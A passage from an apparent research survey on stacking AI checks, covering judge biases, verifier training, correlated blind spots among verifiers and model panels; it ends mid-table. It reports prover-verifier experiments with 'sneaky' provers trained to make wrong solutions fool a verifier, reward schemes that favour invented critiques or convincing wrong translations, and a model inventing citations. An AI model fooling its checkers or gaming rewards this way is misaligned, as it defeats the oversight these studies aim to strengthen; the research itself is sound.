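An experiment that altered the internal activity of four open models gives stronger evidence that the answer drives the verdict. Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that a model had approved and made copies with the final answer increased by one. They recorded the model's internal activity at the answer in each copy, then inserted that activity while the model read the original solution. The solution's text did not change, but 52% to 86% of the verdicts flipped, depending on the model. In those cases, approval had depended on the answer being right, even though the task was to grade the reasoning.

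A model that solves the problem itself and compares answers is checking the answer in a reasonable way, but its approval is poor evidence that the argument holds. This is a serious problem when a layer is meant to check the argument's steps.

### Seeing an earlier verdict

An earlier approval is evidence that an answer is correct, because a useful check passes correct answers more often than wrong ones. But the pipeline has already used that evidence by sending on only the approved answers. If the approval also makes the next check more lenient, the pipeline counts the same evidence twice.

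*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) directly tests how explanations affect security audits of code. Liu and Gao built a program that analyses C and C++ functions and writes notes about which safety checks protect each risky operation. Language models read the notes while auditing pairs of functions, one with a known vulnerability and one with that vulnerability repaired. Some notes were deliberately false. A false assurance stated that the vulnerable function contained the missing safety check, and a false alarm stated that the repaired function lacked it.

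Compared with true notes about the same operations, false assurances reduced the detection of real vulnerabilities by 11 percentage points for DeepSeek's chat model, and by 13 to 19 points for four of seven models tested later. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. An alarm, unlike an assurance, gave the models something to look for, and they often found the safety check in the code. The true notes raised accuracy by only about 2 points, which could be chance.

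This asymmetry matters for gates because a later layer receives only what earlier layers approved, so every verdict it inherits is an approval. In the thousand-candidate example from the section on plausibility filters, the scorer received 170 wrong survivors and accepted 84.5 of them, and the pipeline's precision was 83.5%. If including the coherence gate's approval in the scorer's input lowered its detection rate by 11 percentage points, it would accept about 103 wrong answers and precision would fall to 80.6%. Even if the approval also led it to accept every correct survivor, precision would reach only 82.2%.

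A low earlier score can also lower a judge's verdict. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random from below the pass mark. Average scores fell for seven of the eight judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell the most, by 0.71 points, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. Every earlier score was a failing one, so the experiment doesn't show how much a high one would raise a verdict.

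A second experiment used wrong labels from a system that screens marketing messages for prohibited content. GPT-4.1 reassessed 222 messages that an older classifier had mislabelled. It corrected 21.6% of them when it could not see the old label but only 11.3% when it could. The researchers also attached false labels to 219 messages that the classifier had labelled correctly. GPT-4.1 adopted the false label for about 10% of the messages it had judged correctly without a label.

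Telling the judge to ignore the earlier verdict does not reliably reduce its influence. In the message-screening experiment, a warning reduced the share of changed verdicts from 10% to 4%. On a scoring task, the warning did not reduce the overall shift, and step-by-step reasoning made it larger. Liu and Gao also found that their best instruction failed on new data. It worked better to have the model test each note against the code in a separate call and then show it which notes had failed. This recovered 12 points of accuracy for one model on 300 new pairs. For another, the gain was half as large and could have been due to chance.

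The safest design therefore withholds earlier verdicts from later checks. If a later check needs the earlier layer's findings, as a security auditor might, the pipeline can pass them on as claims to test.

### Averaging correctness with style

A pipeline can also weaken a good correctness check after the check has run. Many judges score several qualities and combine the scores into one number. For example, *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) describes a protocol that scores summaries for accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, then takes a weighted total. If a pipeline gave those four qualities equal weight and released any answer that averaged above 0.8, an answer with a low accuracy score could still be released if its other scores were high enough.

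| Answer | Accuracy | Completeness | Conciseness | Fluency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The two changes cancel, so the list ended at 500." | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| "480 names end. Is times 0.96." | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.70 |

The accuracy scorer correctly gives the wrong answer 0.3 and the right one 1.0. Averaging reverses that ranking, so the pipeline releases the wrong answer and blocks the right one.

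If accuracy has weight w, the threshold is t and the answer is perfect in every other respect, the average reaches the threshold once accuracy reaches:

(t − (1 − w)) / w

If accuracy has a weight of w = 0.25 and the passing threshold is t = 0.8, an answer with a perfect fluency score needs an accuracy score of only 0.2 to pass. Giving accuracy half the weight raises this to 0.6, which still lets fluency make up for serious doubt about accuracy. A separate minimum for accuracy removes the problem, because an answer that scores below it fails however fluent it is. A separate minimum for fluency would still block correct answers that are awkwardly written, so a developer who cares mainly about truth should use fluency only to choose among answers that pass on accuracy.

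Separate thresholds work only if style does not affect the accuracy score. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem with research ideas in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*. They took 600 ideas from published machine-learning papers and had DeepSeek-V3 write 15 variants of each. Some variants changed only the presentation, for example by adding grand claims, while others removed substance, introduced a logical flaw or added useful detail.

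The judges scored the version with more substance higher only 50.4% of the time. When the stronger idea was plainly written and the weaker one was persuasively presented, the stronger idea scored higher 55.4% of the time. Ties counted as failures, so the judges may often have scored both versions equally. Adding a second model that identified each text's style and told the judge how to discount it raised the two figures to 75.9% and 89.9%. Some of this gain may be specific to the test, because that model learned from the same kinds of variants, some of which pair a particular style with weak content.

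### Right verdicts with bad reasons

A judge's explanation may not reveal whether style or an earlier label influenced its verdict, although developers often ask for explanations partly to find this out. Tapwal and colleagues showed judges the same pairs of summaries with no source labels, true labels, swapped labels or an uninformative badge. Labels and badges shifted the judges' stated reasons as well as their rankings. The judges were more stable when they had to record evidence for each criterion, with quotations, before scoring, and could not change that evidence afterwards.

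Even a correct verdict can come with a poor explanation. Wang and colleagues, whose work on mathematical answers is discussed above, also studied reward models that compare two responses, write a critique and choose the better one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's critiques were flawed in 26.1% of its correct choices, compared with 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model built for this task. Some critiques contained false statements about the responses, while others focused on a trivial phrase and missed the main fault.

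Guessing alone could produce figures of this size. A judge that finds the real difference 60% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin will choose correctly 80% of the time, and a quarter of its correct choices will be guesses. But the reported figures may be somewhat too high. The study judged each critique by whether it matched the main points of a human critique, so a valid objection the human had not raised could count as a flaw.

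Training makes the problem worse if the reward depends only on the choice, because a lucky guess then gets the same reward as a sound judgment. When Wang and colleagues added a reward for critiques that matched human ones, two small models also became better at choosing the right response.

### What helps a human checker

People who check a model's answers face similar difficulties. As described earlier, Zhu and colleagues found that neither stronger models nor restyled justifications reliably made wrong answers easier to spot. Those results come from ratings by language models, but 19 undergraduates also judged a set of answers to competition problems in which half the answers were wrong. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the justification. With so few participants, the difference could be chance, but there was no sign that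 the justifications helped.

The same justifications raised the model raters' accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8% when they had to answer without reasoning first. The students could already solve many of the problems, so they had less to gain. Justifications seem most useful to a rater that cannot solve a problem alone but can follow the steps. Qwen3-8B, by contrast, found wrong answers more convincing after reading the reasoning. The raters here were mostly more capable models, which may explain the difference.

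Zhu and colleagues used a balanced score to measure how useful justifications are. They divided the answers into four groups, according to whether each answer was right and whether a rater judged it correctly without the justification. The score is the raters' average accuracy across the four groups when they have the justification, so raters who accept every answer score 0.5.

Adding information raised this score, although restyling had not. For mathematics, another model compared each answer with alternative answers to the same question and added any disagreements to the justification. This raised the score by 0.024 to 0.083 for all three generators on both mathematics benchmarks. For factual questions, where this comparison did not help consistently, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check each claim and mark the doubtful ones, which raised the score by 0.026 to 0.086. Making only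 the generator's least confident answers sound uncertain helped no more than making every answer sound uncertain, because the models' confidence poorly predicted which answers were wrong.

Both successful methods have limits. Comparing answers cannot expose an error that appears in all of them. The fact-checker's marks are also an earlier verdict, and they help because they are usually right. If the fact-checker misses a false claim, the missing mark could reassure a reader, as a false assurance reassured the security auditors. The study tested both methods only on model raters, so their effect on people is unknown.

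### Checking the checker's reasons

If a correct verdict can rest on invented reasons, one remedy is to check the reasons too. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, did this for mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. Their verifier lists the problems it finds in a proof and then gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors, or 0 for a fatally flawed one. At first, training rewarded it only for following the required format and for matching an expert's score:

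score reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

Suppose an expert gives a proof 0.5 because it skips a minor case. A verifier that also gives 0.5, but cites an algebra mistake that isn't there, earns the full reward of 1. A verifier that identifies the missing case but gives the proof 0 earns only 0.5. The reward therefore favours the verifier that invented a flaw over the one that found the real flaw.

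To fix this, experts graded a sample of the verifier's criticisms, and the researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades. The meta-verifier assesses whether the problems the verifier reports exist and whether they justify its score. The verifier's reward became the product of the format, score and meta-verifier rewards, so the verifier gets no reward for a criticism that the meta-verifier rates at 0.

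The average quality of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before. The meta-verifier rated the criticisms, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it, so some of the gain may reflect the meta-verifier's errors. Any real improvement in the criticisms is still useful, even without more accurate scores, when a generator relies on them to repair its proofs.

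The finished system's results are better evidence because human experts graded its final proofs. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. These results show that training and search guided by such a verifier can produce correct proofs, but they do not show how much the meta-verifier contributed.

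A meta-verifier is better at catching invented faults than missed ones, because it reviews the problems that the verifier reports. If the verifier finds nothing wrong with a flawed proof, the meta-verifier has no criticism to examine. Shao and colleagues address this by running the verifier many times, and in their most intensive search a proof had to pass 64 analyses. If each analysis had an independent 5% chance of finding a flaw, all 64 would miss it only about 4% of the time. But if the flaw is of a kind the verifier consistently misses, more analyses barely help.

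Checking reasons also seems to require special training or a reference to compare against. When Wang and colleagues asked general models to judge critiques directly, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 73% of 49 examples, GPT-5 mini on 49% and GPT-4o mini on 27%. When the models instead compared each critique's main points with a human critique, their accuracy rose to 92%, 86% and 73%, respectively. The sample is small, but all three models gained at least 19 percentage points.

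### Training generators to write checkable solutions

Another remedy is to change the generator so that its errors are easier to see. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) began with a model that OpenAI had trained only to answer grade-school mathematics problems correctly. As this training went on, the model's answers improved, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable. People given 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

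The researchers then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. It runs in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using known answers and a mixture of solutions from earlier rounds.
2. The prover writes solutions in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns rewards for incorrect solutions that do so.
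3. The new solutions join the verifier's training data for the next round.

The game aims for completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that a prover of the same kind could write. Neural networks can meet these conditions only approximately.

The verifier still sees only the problem and the solution, so it has no outside evidence when it checks a new answer. Training uses the known answers to teach the verifier to notice persuasive errors and the helpful prover to write solutions that are easier to distinguish from those errors. Over several rounds, sneaky provers took longer to find errors that fooled the verifier. The helpful prover became more accurate, and people with the same time limit judged its solutions more accurately and quickly.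 The sneaky prover's errors became subtler and harder for people to spot, although the researchers warn that this last comparison came from a pilot study with design flaws.

The helpful prover was easier to check but less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the helpful prover's accuracy at about 60% and the other model's at about 80%.

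Kim and Lee avoid this loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. They train a solver only to get correct answers, and a translator then rewrites each solution in a form the verifier can check while keeping the solver's answer. On grade-school problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for Kim and Lee's version of the original game. These were small, older models (Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and a verifier with 1.5 billion), and Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They suggest that the original game may have done badly partly because its prover had no room to reason before writing its proof.

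Separating the translator from the solver creates a new risk, because the translator has to present the solver's answer even when it is wrong. The training reward does little to discourage convincing translations of wrong answers. A translation of a wrong answer receives −2 if it convinces the verifier less than average. If it convinces the verifier more than average, its reward is minus its standardised score, and that reward cannot fall below about −1.7 with the study's four attempts per problem. The translator therefore gets a higher reward by making a wrong answer slightly more convincing than average, and the system depends on the verifier to reject it.

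## How much does another layer add when the checkers share blind spots?

Another layer adds much less when the checkers share blind spots, which are kinds of error that a check accepts nearly every time. A developer can reach almost any level of reliability by adding checks that make mistakes independently. But when checks tend to accept the same errors, each new check removes a smaller share of the errors that remain, and some errors may pass any number of checks. In the main worked example below, about one in 21 accepted answers is wrong after five gates, whereas the usual calculation predicts one in 400.

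### If the gates were independent

A single gate multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by TAR/FAR, its true-accept rate divided by its false-accept rate. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, extends this to a series of gates that must all accept an answer. If the gates err independently on correct answers and independently on wrong ones, their multipliers multiply together, and taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum:

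log-odds after k gates = log-odds before + ln(TAR₁/FAR₁) + … + ln(TARₖ/FARₖ)

Even odds correspond to log-odds of 0, and a gate with a TAR of 0.9 and a FAR of 0.3 adds ln 3, or about 1.1. Starting from even odds, one such gate gives a precision of 75%, two give 90% and three give 96%. A precision of 99.9% needs log-odds of 6.9, which takes seven gates. Together, the seven gates accept only 48% of correct answers, so if half the generator's answers are correct, it has to write about four for each one that passes.

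By the same formula, even very weak gates would be enough. A gate that accepts 90% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones adds only 0.12, but 59 of them would reach 99.9%, if the developer could tolerate losing all but one in 500 correct answers. Extra gates add nothing only when TAR and FAR are equal. Asking the same weak model 59 times is unlikely to produce near certainty, and the formula implies that it could only because it assumes the gates' errors are independent. Aksu analysed shared errors for majority votes but left the case of partly correlated gates open.

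### Why each gate adds less than the one before

Jiangang Han took up that case a month later in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*. As described earlier, he gives each wrong answer its own false-accept rate, α. If the gates decide independently once the answer is fixed, all k of them accept it with probability α^k. Averaging over the generator's wrong answers gives:

share of errors that pass k gates = E[α^k]

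A developer who knows only the mean false-accept rate would calculate (E[α])^k instead. For two or more gates, that figure is too low whenever α varies.

Suppose each gate accepts half of the generator's errors 10% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. One gate then passes 30% of the errors on average. Two gates pass 13% (the average of 1% and 25%) and three pass 6.3%, whereas multiplying the 30% average for each gate would give 9% and 2.7%.

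The cause is the same selection effect as in the thousand-candidate example, where a coherence gate left the scorer with mostly polished errors. After one gate, five-sixths of the surviving errors are the hard kind, so the second gate accepts 43% of the errors it receives. The third accepts 48%, and later gates approach 50%. If the gates accept every correct answer, the first adds 1.20 to the log-odds, the second 0.84 and the third 0.72. Han proves that each gate adds less than the one before for any distribution of α, unless every error has the same rate. The independence formula is therefore correct for one gate but overestimates the benefit of using more.

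Han's main example uses a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its parameters, a and b, give a mean of a/(a + b), and a larger b makes errors with α near 1 rarer. The correlation between two gates' verdicts on the same wrong answer is 1/(a + b + 1). In the example, half the answers are correct before any check, and the gates accept every correct answer. The mean false-accept rate and the correlation are both 0.3, so a is 0.7 and b is about 1.63.

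| Gates | Predicted precision if independent | Precision with correlation of 0.3 | Share of remaining errors that the last gate accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 30% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% | 51% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% | 62% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 74% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% | 86% |

After five gates, wrong answers are about 20 times as common among accepted answers as the independence formula predicts. After ten gates, they are about 3,000 times as common as it predicts.

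With independent gates, the share of errors that get through falls exponentially, because every gate rejects 70% of the errors it receives. With the beta distribution, the gate that follows k others rejects a share b/(a + b + k), so the second gate rejects 49% and the tenth only 14%. When k is large, this share is close to b/k, so the remaining errors fall in proportion to 1/k^b, which is polynomial decay and much slower than exponential. Doubling the number of gates eventually divides the remaining errors by about 2^b, here 3.1, which is slightly less than the 3.3 from adding a single independent gate. A developer would need about 37 gates to catch the 99.8% of errors that five independent gates would catch.

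### Errors that every gate accepts

The beta distribution still lets precision approach 100%, because every error has some chance of rejection. If there are errors that the gates always accept, precision has a ceiling. Let p be the share of answers that are correct before checking and s the share of errors that every gate accepts. As the number of gates grows, E[α^k] falls towards s, and precision approaches:

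p / (p + (1 − p)·s)

If half the answers are correct and the gates always accept 10% of the errors, precision can never exceed 90.9%. Together, the gates can add at most −ln 0.1, or 2.3, to the log-odds that an accepted answer is correct, which is less than two independent gates with a false-accept rate of 0.3 each would add. The mean false-accept rate doesn't affect this ceiling, so a verifier that catches all the remaining errors on the first attempt has the same ceiling as one that needs ten attempts.

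Another layer can lower the minimum error rate a system can reach only if it rejects some of the errors in the existing verifier's blind spot. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) tested this in a simulation by replacing one verifier with four whose blind spots were independent, so that an answer passed only if all four accepted it. The blind-spot rate fell from 76% to 40%, and the minimum error rate fell from 25% to 14%. Checking a random 40% of the items against a perfect judge was cheaper but lowered the error rate only to 22%, because most of those checks went to items the verifier already judged well. The four-verifier result assumes independent blind spots, which real models may not have.

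### When another gate makes the output worse

So far the gates have accepted every correct answer. Real verifiers reject some, and they may reject certain correct answers repeatedly, such as valid code in an unusual style. Han therefore gives each correct answer its own true-accept rate, β:

log-odds after k gates = log-odds before + ln E[β^k] − ln E[α^k]

Each gate now removes both correct and wrong answers, so it helps only if it removes a larger share of the wrong ones than of the correct ones. In Han's example, the errors are the same as before, and the gates accept correct answers 67% of the time on average, with rates that follow a Beta(8, 4) distribution.

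| Gates | Predicted precision if independent | Precision with varying rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| 2 | 83.2% | 75.1% |
| 3 | 91.7% | 77.6% |
| 5 | 98.2% | 78.7% |
| 10 | 99.97% | 75.1% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 62.3% |

Precision peaks at five gates and then falls. Of the original answers, 18% of the correct ones and 4.9% of the wrong ones pass all five. Most of the remaining errors are of a kind that gates usually accept, so a sixth gate accepts 77.7% of them but only 76.5% of the remaining correct answers. Precision is lower after 20 gates than after one, and in the model it eventually falls to zero.

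Average acceptance rates don't show how a long series of gates will perform. A single gate accepts correct answers 2.2 times as often as wrong ones, which under Aksu's rule would be a reason to add more gates. But the long-run result depends on the share of answers that gates almost always accept. If that share is smaller among correct answers than among wrong ones, a long enough series of gates will remove correct answers faster than errors.

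Han's formula doesn't support his suggestion that this problem disappears when the generator keeps trying until an answer passes. He reasons that false rejections then add time but don't reduce precision. As noted earlier, however, resampling cannot raise a pipeline's accuracy above the precision of its accepted answers, and here that precision falls.

### Estimating the correlation from two verdicts

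A developer can estimate the correlation without running a long series of gates:

1. Collect wrong answers that the pipeline's own generator has written, using problems with known solutions.
2. Run the verifier twice on each one, with enough randomness that its verdicts can differ.
3. Count how many errors the verifier accepts twice, once and never.

Suppose that of 1,000 wrong answers, the verifier accepts 153 twice, 294 once and 553 never. It has given 600 acceptances in 2,000 verdicts, so the mean false-accept rate is 0.3. The share it accepts twice, 0.153, estimates E[α²]. If the verdicts were independent, it would be 0.3², or 0.09. The correlation is the excess over independence, divided by the largest excess possible:

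(0.153 − 0.09) / (0.3 − 0.09) = 0.30

The excess is largest when the two verdicts always match, so that the verifier accepts 300 errors twice and the other 700 never. If the verdicts were uncorrelated, it would accept about 90 errors twice, 420 once and 490 never.

The ceiling is much harder to estimate because it depends on whether the verifier accepts some errors every time or only almost every time. An error with an α of 0.97 passes five checks 86% of the time, so in a small test it looks much like one with an α of 1. Han simulated two cases, one in which 10% of the errors had an α of 0.97 and one in which 10% had an α of 1. The true ceilings were 100% and 91%, respectively, but the results were nearly identical with five verdicts per error. The difference was detectable with 50. In general, R verdicts are too few to distinguish an α of 1 from one within about 1/R of it. This uncertainty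 matters less for a pipeline with only a few gates, because errors with an α of 0.97 will mostly get through.

Han tested the method only on synthetic data. With 4,000 simulated errors and a true correlation of 0.30, two verdicts per error gave an estimate of 0.274, and three or more gave almost exact estimates. A model fitted to eight verdicts per error predicted a precision of 95.4% after five gates; the true figure was 95.3%. These tests show that the estimators recover the right answer when the data follow the theory's assumptions, but not that real verifiers follow them. In July 2026, Han said measurements on real pairs of generators and verifiers were still in progress.

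The theory also treats the gates as interchangeable, which fits repeated runs of one verifier better than a series of different models. Experiments are needed to measure how much a different model helps.

### An earlier version of the problem

Software engineers faced the same problem with programs written by people. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. The calculated reliability depends on the versions failing independently. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways used the same approach for signals.

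Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared their outputs with a trusted version's.

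Of the 27 programs, 23 gave the right output on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But several programs failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight failed together. The students also named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the hardest. People can make the same mistakes without communicating, because the difficulty lies in the task.

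Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages in 69 attempts, 48 of which passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the million tests, compared with 115 expected from their individual failure rates.

Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger. Agents made this mistake in all three languages. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least one test, 81 failed exactly the same tests.

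Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues took a majority vote within every possible set of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting a single bad program, which accounted for more than half of all individual failures. Voting did little about the shared mistake, and at the 95th percentile, failures fell only from 429 for single programs to 419 for sets of three.

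### Models checking their own errors

A verifier built on the same model as the generator is the obvious candidate for a shared blind spot. To measure the effect, Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks that ranged from Sudoku to graduate-level science. Each model judged its own solutions, solutions from other models in its family and solutions from other families. (A family is a group of related models from one developer, such as Qwen3.)

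Models that were better at solving problems tended to have higher false-accept rates on solutions from themselves and their own family, but slightly lower rates on solutions from other families. For the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, the verifier gain was almost zero when they checked their own answers, larger when they checked answers within their family, and largest when they checked across families. Training that improves reasoning made the Qwen models more lenient towards their own errors and more useful as checkers of other families.

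Lu and colleagues also measured how similar pairs of models were by comparing numerical representations of their solutions to the same problems. The verifier accepted more wrong answers when the two models were more similar. This held both within and across model families, which suggests that the similarity of two models' solutions matters more than whether they share a developer.

Part of the advantage of cross-family checking may come from checking weaker models. When a strong model checks its own work, most of the answers are already right, so there is little to gain. When it checks other families, many of the generators are weaker and make errors that are easier to detect. An average over all the other families therefore combines the effect of using a checker from a different family with the effect of checking weaker generators.

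*Verification Mirage* tested whether models accept their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models. Six open models answered questions about medical images from five datasets, and each then judged the wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. The analysis adjusted for how lenient each verifier was overall and how convincing each model's errors were overall. After these adjustments, all six verifiers were still more likely to accept their own errors, with odds between 2.3 and 8.5 times higher than for other models' errors. A verifier that accepts half of another model's errors would therefore accept about 70% to 90% of comparable errors of its own.

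The verifiers may have made the same mistake again, which is a simpler explanation than that they recognised their own style. When a model answered the question again without seeing the earlier wrong answer, it gave the same or a compatible answer 79% of the time. Telling a verifier to solve the problem independently therefore does little if the same model solves it. More rounds didn't help much either. When the verifier's comments went back to the generator in a five-round loop, between 67% and 96% of the initially wrong answers ended up wrong and approved, depending on the dataset. The loop corrected at most 5.9%.

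The same model did somewhat better with a narrower question. In one test, it compared an answer it had approved with another of its answers and picked out the smallest visible difference. A fresh run then looked for that feature in the image without seeing either answer. This check withdrew 23.9% of the false acceptances and 12.1% of the true ones. As an extra gate, it adds about 0.14 to the log-odds, which is useful but much less than the 1.2 that an independent gate with a FAR of 0.3 could add.

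A reviewer from a different model also makes errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) classified the faults that model reviewers reported in generated documents as real or false. When the reviewer was the same model as the generator, 25% of the reported faults were real (374 of 1,480). When it was a different model, 28% were real (771 of 2,759). Different-model reviewers rated 70% of their real findings as critical or major, compared with 55% for same-model reviewers. A second model may therefore find more important faults, but most of the faults it reported in this test were false.

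### Panels of different models

A panel of several different models might help more than one. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much independent information such a panel contains. Nine models from seven families judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli used the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer.

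Kohli calculated the correlation between every two judges' errors and converted the average into an effective number of votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is their average correlation. Nine judges count as nine independent votes when φ is 0 and as one when φ is 1. The measured average was 0.39, so the nine judges counted as about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would count as only 2.6.

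The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Asking the judges to reason step by step slightly increased the correlation between their errors. Methods that give more weight to better judges closed at most 11% of the gap between 72% and 94%, except for one that improved results on some data and worsened them on other data.

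Of these results, the cases in which all nine judges agreed most closely resemble a series of gates that must all accept. A single judge was right about 68% of the time, which is odds of about two to one. A unanimous verdict was right 90.9% of the time, or ten to one, so the eight extra judges multiplied the odds of being right by less than five. If the judges had been independent, a unanimous verdict would have been wrong about once in 5,000 cases, but it was wrong about once in 11.

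Kohli's results may exaggerate the problem for questions with clear answers. The dataset focuses on sentence pairs on which people disagree, so some shared "errors" may be defensible readings that most annotators did not choose. But the pattern also appeared on the easiest items, where at least 80% of people agreed and the nine judges were worth 2.7 votes. When the judges instead chose the better of two responses, they were worth 2.0 votes.

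In Kohli's study, choosing judges from different families made little difference. The average correlation was 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them, and the three most similar pairs all came from different families. This need not contradict Lu and colleagues, who compared a verifier with the model whose answers it checks. Kohli compared judges with each other on sentences that none of them had written. Two judges from different companies can share many errors and still have less in common than a model has with itself. Kohli's panel also had only two same-family pairs, too few for a precise comparison.

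*VStress* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) recommends measuring dependence instead of inferring it from the models' names. In tests with five verifier calls per item, calls that shared a cause of error agreed more often but were less accurate when they agreed. With those calls, the system gave a verdict on 90% of items and was right on 75% of those. With calls chosen for low measured dependence, it gave a verdict on 59% of items and was right on 92%. However, the study's measures of dependence are hard to reconcile. The overlap between errors falls from 0.78 for repeated calls to one model to 0.32 for calls to different model families, while a correlation for the same pairs rises from 0.21 to 0.69.

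Pairwise correlations also don't determine how often a whole panel of checkers fails together. Suppose three checkers are each wrong half the time, and any two are wrong together a quarter of the time, as if they were independent. Two different sets of four equally likely cases fit these rates. In the first set, all three checkers are wrong in one case, and a different single checker is wrong in each of the other three. In the second, no checker is wrong in one case, and a different pair is wrong in each of the other three. Every pairwise correlation is zero in both sets, but all three checkers fail together 25% of the time in the first and never in the second.

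Chen (2026) uses a general version of this argument in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* to show that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often all the models fail on the same question. That rate limits the accuracy of any system that returns one of the models' answers, because it cannot choose a correct answer if no model gave one. On MATH-500, all 67 models in the study were wrong on 17 of 330 questions, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the average pairwise correlation predicted 2.1%, and one fitted to every pair separately predicted 2.3%. The gap grew as Chen added models to the pool.

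Seventeen questions are few, and some may reflect faults in the answer key or the automatic marking. The rate also depends on the format. When 79 graduate-level science questions came with answer options, at least one model got each question right. When Chen removed the options, there were ten questions that every model got wrong. If 50 or more models choose from four options, at least one is likely to pick the right answer even if none can work it out. Five model judges graded the answers to the version without options, and their shared errors could have affected the count.

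Chen's study concerns models that answer questions, so its failure rates don't apply directly to models that check answers. But it does show that the value of a mixed panel depends on whether its models are similarly accurate. Across all sets of three drawn from 15 models, a majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best of the three on a hard benchmark, because weaker models outvoted the stronger one. Among models of similar accuracy, a vote over three answers from different models was 2.7 points more accurate than a vote over three answers from the best model alone, and the correlation between errors was 0.42 rather than 0.80.

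## Does a checked proof establish the intended claim?

A checked proof establishes the intended claim only if its reasoning is sound and the statement it proves means what people intended. Developers check machine-written mathematics in two main ways. A language model can read a proof in ordinary language and look for mistakes, or a small program called a kernel can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. The kernel is much better at catching bad reasoning, but neither check reliably detects when a sound proof proves the wrong statement.

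### A verifier that reads ordinary language

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system that works entirely in ordinary language. A generator writes a solution, a verifier looks for flaws, and a reviser tries to repair them. All three call a Gemini model. The process repeats until the verifier approves a solution or the number of attempts reaches a preset limit.

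Verification is a separate step because the model can recognize flaws in a finished solution that it missed while writing it. This works when the model has well-chosen instructions and sees the solution without the long reasoning that produced it. The researchers suggest two reasons but did not test them. Training may encourage a model to bluff when it is unsure, or the reasoning may make a wrong conclusion seem more likely. The second reason fits the experiments by Tu and colleagues, in which most judges accepted more wrong answers after reading the generator's reasoning.

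The verifier also lets Aletheia report that it couldn't solve a problem. Aletheia returned solutions to fewer than 60% of a set of PhD-level exercises, but more than 82% of those solutions were correct. It answered 29 of 30 olympiad-level problems and scored 96% on those 29.

Some plausible errors still get through. Before the model could search the web, it sometimes invented papers to support its claims. With search and training in how to use it, the model cited fewer obviously invented papers but still misreported real ones. In one case it cited a 1976 paper for a "classical result" that the paper does not contain.

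### What happened on 700 open problems

In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran Aletheia on 700 problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős that Thomas Bloom's online database listed as open. They report in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026) that the verifier let through 212 responses. Mathematicians judged 200 of these definitely right or wrong and marked the other 12 as ambiguous, in some cases because the question was open-ended.

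| Experts' verdict | Responses | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
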